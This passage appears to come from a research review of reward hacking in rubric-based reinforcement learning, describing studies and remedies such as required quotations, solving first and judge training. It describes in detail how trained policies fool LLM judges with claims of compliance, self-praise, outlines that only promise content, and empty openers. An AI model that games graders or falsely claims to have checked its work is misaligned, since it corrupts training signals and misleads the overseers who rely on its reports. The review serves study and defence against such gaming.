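The judge in this study almost certainly scored directly. Its instructions asked for a list of true or false verdicts without explanations, and its output was limited to 512 tokens. Qwen3-32B can reason before it answers, and the paper doesn't mention whether this feature was on, but the limit would have left little room for it. The study therefore shows that policies can exploit a direct-scoring judge by claiming compliance, but not whether a judge that reasoned would have resisted those claims.

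#### Where the claims came from

The claims of compliance most likely came from the teacher, which was instructed to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of its answers included such claims alongside real content. The small model learned to imitate both. Reinforcement learning then favoured the claims because they were easier to produce than a derivation and the judge accepted them. By then, a claim of compliance was a very weak indicator of whether the answer was right.

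The exploitation also weakened the training signal. The algorithm learns by comparing eight responses to the same question, and by step 600 all eight received full marks on 41.2% of questions. On those questions, the rubric scores no longer separated good responses from empty ones.

The problem persisted in a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score. The policy learned to write outlines that told the reader what an answer should include. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it recommended giving a numerical example and discussing performance but did neither, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading them lowered the policy's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The policy promised content in this run and claimed to have supplied it in the earlier one, but both times the judge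 gave credit for a mention of the required content.

### A reward for self-praise, added on purpose

Other researchers had already seen policies praise themselves during rubric training. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* by Huang and colleagues (2025) is one report of policies exploiting their judges through self-praise, flattery or length. In a study by He and colleagues (2025), long self-evaluations fooled judges, and the researchers added rubric criteria to discourage them.

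In ordinary training, it's hard to tell when such behaviour begins or which of a judge's many biases caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by creating the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses this reward:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't. The feature was explicit self-praise in some runs, and certain words, a friendly closing phrase or a particular layout in others. The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the bonus rose and the rubric score fell.

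They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and health questions from the HealthBench benchmark. They dated the start of reward hacking to the first step at which the bonus made up a substantial part of the average reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses. The exact step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result.

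Self-praise began rising sharply at about step 478 on VerInstruct and step 460 on HealthBench, whereas policies that exploited bonuses for words and closing phrases started doing so between steps 68 and 116. The difficulty of producing self-praise can't explain the delay, because the untrained model produced it in 95% of attempts when asked to.

The researchers suggest that self-praise spread slowly because it seldom appeared in good responses. To measure this, they used responses from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and calculated an odds ratio:

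odds ratio = odds of self-praise in successful responses / odds of self-praise in unsuccessful responses

Early in training on VerInstruct, the odds ratio between self-praise and success was 0.53. If 10% of unsuccessful responses contained self-praise, about 5.6% of successful ones would. Self-praise was therefore mild evidence that a response had failed. Features with odds ratios closer to 1 tended to spread sooner, though this pattern is based on only six runs. They may have spread sooner because they often appeared in responses that were already earning high rewards.

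Once self-praise spread, it did more damage than any other bonus. The table shows scores on separate benchmarks after training, where IFBench measures instruction following.

| Training | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct | HealthBench, after training on health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a layout | 27.3 | Not reported |
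| Bonus for a closing phrase | Not reported | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Training without any bonus raised the model's HealthBench score to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

A general benchmark might not show this loss. On an Arena-Hard test, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge gave it higher scores because of the habits it had learned. On the health questions, the score was lower with the bonus (8.5) than without it (10.6).

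CHERRL shows what a policy does when self-praise is rewarded, but it can't show that judges reward self-praise, since the researchers added the reward on purpose. The bonus was also large. Self-praise could add 0.5 to a rubric score that normally runs from 0 to 1, while in Xu and colleagues' experiment, a claim of careful revision raised a small judge's scores by about 0.8 points on a scale of 1 to 10. A weaker bias would probably take longer to exploit and might do less damage. When the CHERRL researchers repeated some runs with a bonus of 0.3, features with lower odds ratios still took longer to spread.

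The self-praise was hard to spot from a few responses read separately. A monitor that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 points in training raised no alarm in the HealthBench self-praise run. On VerInstruct it raised an alarm at step 332, well before the behaviour was established. An agent that could compare early and late responses and count phrases dated both onsets to within six steps.

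### The gap between training judges and stronger ones

Two more studies from 2026 measure how far a training judge's scores drift from those of stronger judges. Neither reports how much of the gap comes from responses' claims about themselves.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's responses to a separate test. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. GPT-4o-mini's errors nearly all favoured the policy. Criteria that it rejected and Claude accepted never exceeded 3.1% of the total.

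In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Both judges had to explain each verdict before giving it. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same responses.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated:

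exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. By the end of training, most of what the policy was learning to get credit for was missing from its responses, according to the panel. A written explanation for each criterion did not prevent this. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

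The judge's ability therefore mattered a great deal, even between two judges that both explained their verdicts. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b wrongly credited about 5% of each. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a relative of the Qwen3-32B judge in *OPD Before RL*, wrongly credited 37% and 31%. The Qwen3-32B judge's acceptance of bare claims may have been part of a more general leniency.

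Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. A response's claim to have covered a topic could lead to any of the three mistakes, so the figures don't measure how often such claims were responsible.

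Better judging also couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without one. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and the trained policy's responses became more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

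The judge that held up well here, gpt-oss-120b, also gave a 9 to the refused essay. The difference may be that a general instruction to score a response lets the judge accept that a refusal was right, whereas a rubric has it check for particular facts, and a refusal contains none of them. Training time may also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues stopped at around 475 steps, and the steep rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment came only after 700 to 1,000. The two studies used different batch sizes, so their steps aren't directly comparable, but a longer run against gpt-oss-120b might have uncovered a similar weakness.

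## Ways of making a judge check, and what they cost

A response's claim to be correct can raise its score directly or by changing the reasoning the judge writes. A remedy has to weaken at least one of these effects without making the judge reject too many good answers. Most judges could be somewhat stricter. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, 60% to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes were wrong answers they accepted. The rest were correct answers they rejected, including competition maths solutions in unusual notation.

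Developers can change the judge's instructions, the order in which it works, the information it receives, or its training.

### Changing the instructions

The remedy that adds the least work is to tell the judge what might mislead it. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares such a warning with self-critique. The warning described a particular bias before the judge chose between two answers. With self-critique, the judge chose as usual, then analysed whether the bias had influenced its choice and reconsidered.

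Each test used 500 pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions. In the authority test, a model added invented citations and institutional references to the wrong answer but not the correct one. In the confidence test, the wrong answer used assertive wording and the correct one sounded unsure. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer.

| Test | Judge | Standard prompt | With a warning | With self-critique |
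|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| Authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Authority | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Confidence | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Confidence | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |

Assertive wording did little harm to begin with, so the authority test is more informative about the remedies. With the standard prompt, Claude got 106 of the authority pairs wrong. The warning fixed 62 of these and self-critique fixed 28. Judging by the final scores, the warning also caused three new errors and self-critique caused none.

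Self-critique often failed even though the judge identified the citation as invented and the answer as false. The judge still labelled its original choice unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. It had been asked whether it was biased, not whether the answer was right.

The main weakness of the authority test is that the citations were always on the wrong answer. A judge that simply avoided citations, as Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models did, would have scored 100% without checking anything. Yin and colleagues didn't test honest citations on correct answers, so we don't know how many good answers the warning would lead a judge to reject. The warning adds almost no computation, while self-critique adds two steps to every judgment.

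Both remedies also named the bias in advance, which a developer often can't do. Claude's authority score was 80.8% when the critique prompt asked only about "any systematic bias" and 84.4% when the prompt named the bias. THEATER's warning against superficial reasoning brought smaller gains than the one about authority.

A stronger instruction tells the model to ignore certain text. *CodeCrash* (2025) tested this with misleading comments in code, although its models were solving problems about the code, not grading it. When DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, the comments lowered its accuracy from 67.8% to 39.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. When it reasoned step by step, the comments lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 70.2%, and the instruction raised it to 82.1%. With the instruction, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B gained almost nothing when answering directly, and only 1.9 and 0.6 points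 when reasoning. Telling a judge to disregard a claim may therefore help very little if it scores directly, and may remove only part of the claim's effect if it reasons first.

A warning can also bring back errors that other measures had removed. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges looked for answers that relied on outdated documents, using a record of which documents had been replaced. When the record had gaps, the judges missed faults. A truthful warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms that the record had prevented. The paper recommends counting a catch only if the judge gives the right reason, because a suspicious judge can otherwise get credit for an irrelevant objection.

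### Requiring a quotation

A judge that restates a claim can give credit without pointing to anything in the response. One way to prevent this is to require a quotation from the response for every criterion the judge marks as met.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues combined this requirement with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone, which roughly halved one policy's average score. For their final evaluations, GPT-4o-mini gave two verdicts on each criterion, one as an ordinary grader would and one that excluded unsupported claims. It also had to copy one or two passages exactly and give their line numbers. A script then checked that the quoted words appeared on those lines.

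To give good answers some protection, the prompt allowed the judge to withdraw credit only if it was highly confident that the response was substituting claims for content. A sentence of self-praise was not supposed to cancel real evidence elsewhere in the response.

Here is how the requirement would work on a question from their science data, which asks how the pH of water depends on temperature. Three of its criteria are:

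- The response states that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7 (10 points).
- It mentions that auto-ionization, in which water molecules split into ions, absorbs heat (9 points).
- It notes that pH values should be reported with the temperature of the measurement (4 points).

Suppose that these are the only criteria and that a response reads:

> The pH of pure water changes with temperature, so it is not always 7. This answer also explains the energetics of auto-ionization and the correct way to report pH. It meets every criterion.

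A judge that accepts the claims awards all 23 points, for a reward of 1.0. A judge that must quote evidence can support the first criterion with the response's first sentence, but not the second, because no passage states that auto-ionization absorbs heat. The response also doesn't include an instruction to report the temperature. The reward falls to 10/23, or about 0.43.

The script alone would not have produced this result. A careless judge could quote "explains the energetics of auto-ionization" in support of the second criterion, and the script would find those words in the response. The script can catch an invented quotation, but the judge still has to tell whether the quoted words state a fact or only claim that the response states it.

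A quotation also shows only that the content is present, not that it is true. If a fourth criterion required the pH of pure water at 100 °C and the response gave 5.1, the judge could quote that figure even though the correct value is about 6.1. Wang and colleagues' prompt instructed the judge not to treat ordinary mistakes or hallucinations as reward hacking, which is sensible for a test of missing content but leaves factual errors to some other check. Claims of verification are harder still. If a criterion requires tested code, the judge can quote "I ran the tests and they all passed" whether or not the tests were run.

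A judge can't show that an answer is concise or well organised by quoting one line, so for such criteria the prompt let it cite the whole response and leave the quotation blank. Responses often claim to have these qualities, and the quotation requirement doesn't stop the judge from repeating those claims without checking them.

How many answers are rejected depends partly on how the procedure handles a failed quotation check. A check can fail because the judge found the right passage but changed an apostrophe while copying it. Wang and colleagues' regrading procedure removed credit when the quoted text was missing. *SoK* (2026), a proposal for grading legal exams, instead treats a failed check as a fault in the grading system and never deducts marks from the candidate. This is fairer for an exam, but someone then has to repeat or review the grading.

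Requiring a judge to give evidence only for credit will tend to make it strict. Requiring evidence only for complaints will tend to make it lenient, because rejection becomes harder. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) numbered the sentences of a source document and had the judge cite one for each error it reported. Complaints about error-free answers fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer.

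### Changing the order of work

If the judge solves the problem before using the response, the response's claims can't influence the judge's solution. Zhou found that this almost eliminated false acceptances, while telling the judge to recompute the answer did not. In the strictest version, the judge solved the problem without ever seeing the response, and the response passed only if the final answers matched.

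On 1,319 grade-school maths problems, this procedure accepted about 1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3% of correct ones. A panel of three judges from different model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. The judges had all read the same persuasive answers, so their mistakes overlapped.

Solving first also worked when it supplied the reward in training. Over two rounds, the ordinary judge's false acceptance rate on a fixed set of problems rose from 65% to 89%. When the reward came from blind solving, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better reward prevented the policy from learning to mislead the judge, but didn't make it more accurate at mathematics.

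Having a judge commit to its own solution before judging requires a judge that can solve the task. Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured the gap between how often they accepted their choice and how often it passed hidden tests. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. It increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

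Solving the problem also takes more computation. In a repeat of the training experiment with a different policy, the solver had up to 2,048 tokens for each problem and the judge that read the response had 256, so some of the solver's advantage may have come from having more room to reason.

Essays and plans have no final answer to match, but a judge can still set its criteria in advance. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges write criteria once for each question and use them for every pair of answers. This led to 16.1% fewer contradictory verdicts when the answers swapped places, and 11.0% fewer contradictions within the overall ranking. But a judge could consistently favour responses that praise themselves, so greater consistency doesn't show that it resists their claims. Tapwal and colleagues' evidence-first procedure also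 delays the verdict, but its judges declared so many ties that its value is hard to assess.

Feng and colleagues also found that combining verdicts from a panel of different models usually improved consistency a little, while debates between copies of one model often made it much worse. More discussion therefore can't replace fixing the criteria first.

### Taking the claims out

Removing a response's claims about itself before the judge sees it prevents those claims from affecting the judge's rationale or score. A program could easily strip the code comments in Moon and colleagues' experiment. In ordinary prose, another model would probably have to find the claims, which adds a step and a new source of mistakes.

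Removing claims doesn't always make a difference. In a randomised test in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), judges assessed coding agents' software fixes alongside either the agent's closing message about the fix or an unrelated message from the same agent. Compared with the unrelated message, the message about the fix changed false acceptance by −1.2 points for Gemini, +0.2 for GPT-5 mini and +0.7 for GPT-6 Sol, and changed acceptance of working fixes by less than half a point. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

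These results are very different from those in *Gaming the Judge*, where false claims of progress had a large effect. The newer test used the agents' ordinary messages, not ones rewritten to mislead, and the judges could also read the code. The intervals around the results still allow for effects of a few points, but a developer with a similar set-up would probably neither gain nor lose much by hiding the message.

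Removing a claim discards useful evidence when the claim reports a real test. Suppose that 60% of an agent's fixes work, and that it reports passing tests for 90% of its working fixes and 30% of its broken ones. A judge that sees this report should raise its estimate that the fix works from 60% to about 82%. If a filter removes the report, the estimate stays at 60%. If the test log exists, replacing the claim with the log is better, because the log shows the judge what the agent ran and what happened.

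The loss shrinks during training against the judge, as reports of passing tests become common for broken fixes too.

Some claims a response makes about itself are also part of its working. In "Substituting x = 3 gives 14, as required", the writer claims to have checked the answer but also gives the judge a calculation to check. A filter should keep that sentence and remove "I have verified this answer". A crude filter would delete both, and the response might then lose marks for a missing step.

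### Supplying a trusted answer

Giving the judge a reference answer serves much the same purpose as having it solve the problem first, but doesn't require it to be able to solve the problem. Someone else has to supply a correct answer. Zheng and colleagues' test of both methods was too small to show which works better.

Both methods check only the final answer. If a response gives the right price for the jacket after two mistakes that cancel out, it matches both the judge's own answer of $54 and the reference. If it also claims to have confirmed the price by a second method, neither comparison shows whether it did. Sun and colleagues' judges often excused broken reasoning after confirming the final answer, so a correct reference could make a judge less likely to examine the steps.

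Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a reference helped on questions with a single answer but hurt on news summaries, where many different summaries can be good. Showing the judge the original article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of this gain. With only the reference, the judge did no better than with neither, and both results were close to chance. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

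For summaries, giving the judge the source article helped much more. On a benchmark of claims checked against sources, it raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795, where 0.5 is chance. The weakest judge with the source beat the strongest without it, even though the judges' prices differed by at least a factor of ten. With only the most relevant 11% of a source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text, so the extra text needn't cost much.

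#### Accepting an answer that isn't there

A reference answer is useful only if the judge compares the response with it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges don't. They discovered the problem when a training run collapsed and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. In a later test, about 94% of the responses contained only a heading that introduced reasoning. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted about 90% of these responses even though it had a reference answer for every question.

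The researchers then tested ten empty responses on five sets of maths and general questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the other six were reasoning openers, such as a heading for a solution or a promise to work step by step. Every judge saw the question, the empty response and the reference answer, and should have rejected every response.

On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%. But GPT-4o accepted one opener on 53.6% of grade-school maths questions, and Claude accepted a blank space on 57.7% of competition maths questions.

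These prompts asked general-purpose judges only for a yes or no. Zhao and colleagues also tried a chain-of-thought prompt and took the majority of five verdicts. The table shows false acceptance rates (%) averaged over all ten responses. The overall figures for the two Llama judges with reasoning are averages of their results on the five question sets.

| Judge | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning and votes | Grade-school maths, direct | Grade-school maths, reasoning and votes |
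|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 50.9 | 87.6 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 40.4 | 12.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 41.5 | 79.1 | 77.9 |

Reasoning and voting helped three of the four judges overall, but the rates remained very high, and Qwen2.5-7B became much worse. On grade-school maths, three judges accepted more empty responses when they reasoned. The experiment changed the prompt and the voting together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

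Reasoning does the most harm on the easiest problems, which seems odd. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rates are high in large models because the judge may solve the problem, see that its solution matches the reference, and answer yes without considering the response. They had noticed Claude 4 sometimes solving the question instead of comparing the two answers it was given. A prompt that encourages reasoning could make this more likely whenever the judge can solve the problem. If so, the judge does an independent calculation but compares the result with the reference instead of the response.

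The results of hiding the question from the judge support this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general questions. A judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, so the researchers recommend hiding it only for maths. They don't report how many correct answers a judge rejects without the question.

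An empty opener differs from a self-claim because it asserts nothing about the response and comes with no answer. A judge that accepts one has skipped the comparison with the reference, rather than been persuaded that anything was checked. A self-claim such as "I have double-checked this" usually follows an actual answer and may be true. It can mislead even a judge that reads the response carefully.

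### Training the judge

Zhao and colleagues fixed most of the problem with empty responses by adding examples of them to the judges' training data. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a response, a reference answer and a verdict. They then had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these fragments as wrong. None of the ten test responses was in the training data.

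The resulting judge, based on Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6%. Another judge, trained from the same base model on the original 160,000 examples alone, accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% in the worst case. Ordinary training on judging therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the added fragments mainly lowered the worst-case rate.

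The added training had little effect on ordinary judging. Agreement with people was 0.90 with the fragments and 0.91 without them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on one benchmark and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder one. These figures combine wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, so they don't show whether the new judge rejected more correct answers.

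Training on empty openers may not teach a judge to discount a response's claims about itself. The openers contain no answer, so the judge can learn to reject them for that reason alone, which wouldn't help it reject a wrong answer followed by a claim of verification. Zhao and colleagues leave for future work the statements of reflection and self-verification that come at the end of a response.

There is some evidence that training against one set of biases transfers poorly to others. Yin and colleagues also tested a critic trained separately to detect four biases, which did not include authority, confidence or formatting. It improved all three judges' authority scores, though by less than the warning did. It slightly lowered gpt-oss-120b's and Gemma's scores on assertive wording and did not change Claude's. It lowered all three judges' scores when the wrong answer had more polished formatting.

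A more direct approach would be to train on matched examples. Each answer, whether correct or wrong, would appear once with a claim of checking and once without, and would have the same label both times. The claim would then be equally common among correct and wrong answers (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the judge could predict the label only from the answer. Including correct answers matters because a judge trained on claims attached only to wrong answers could learn to reject every response that mentions a check.

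The labels would need to come from known answers or real tests. In Zhao and colleagues' original data, they came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted two thirds of empty responses. This would seldom have affected the labels, because ordinary answers are rarely empty. Self-claims are much more common, so if the labeling model accepted them without checking, the judge trained on its labels would learn to do the same.
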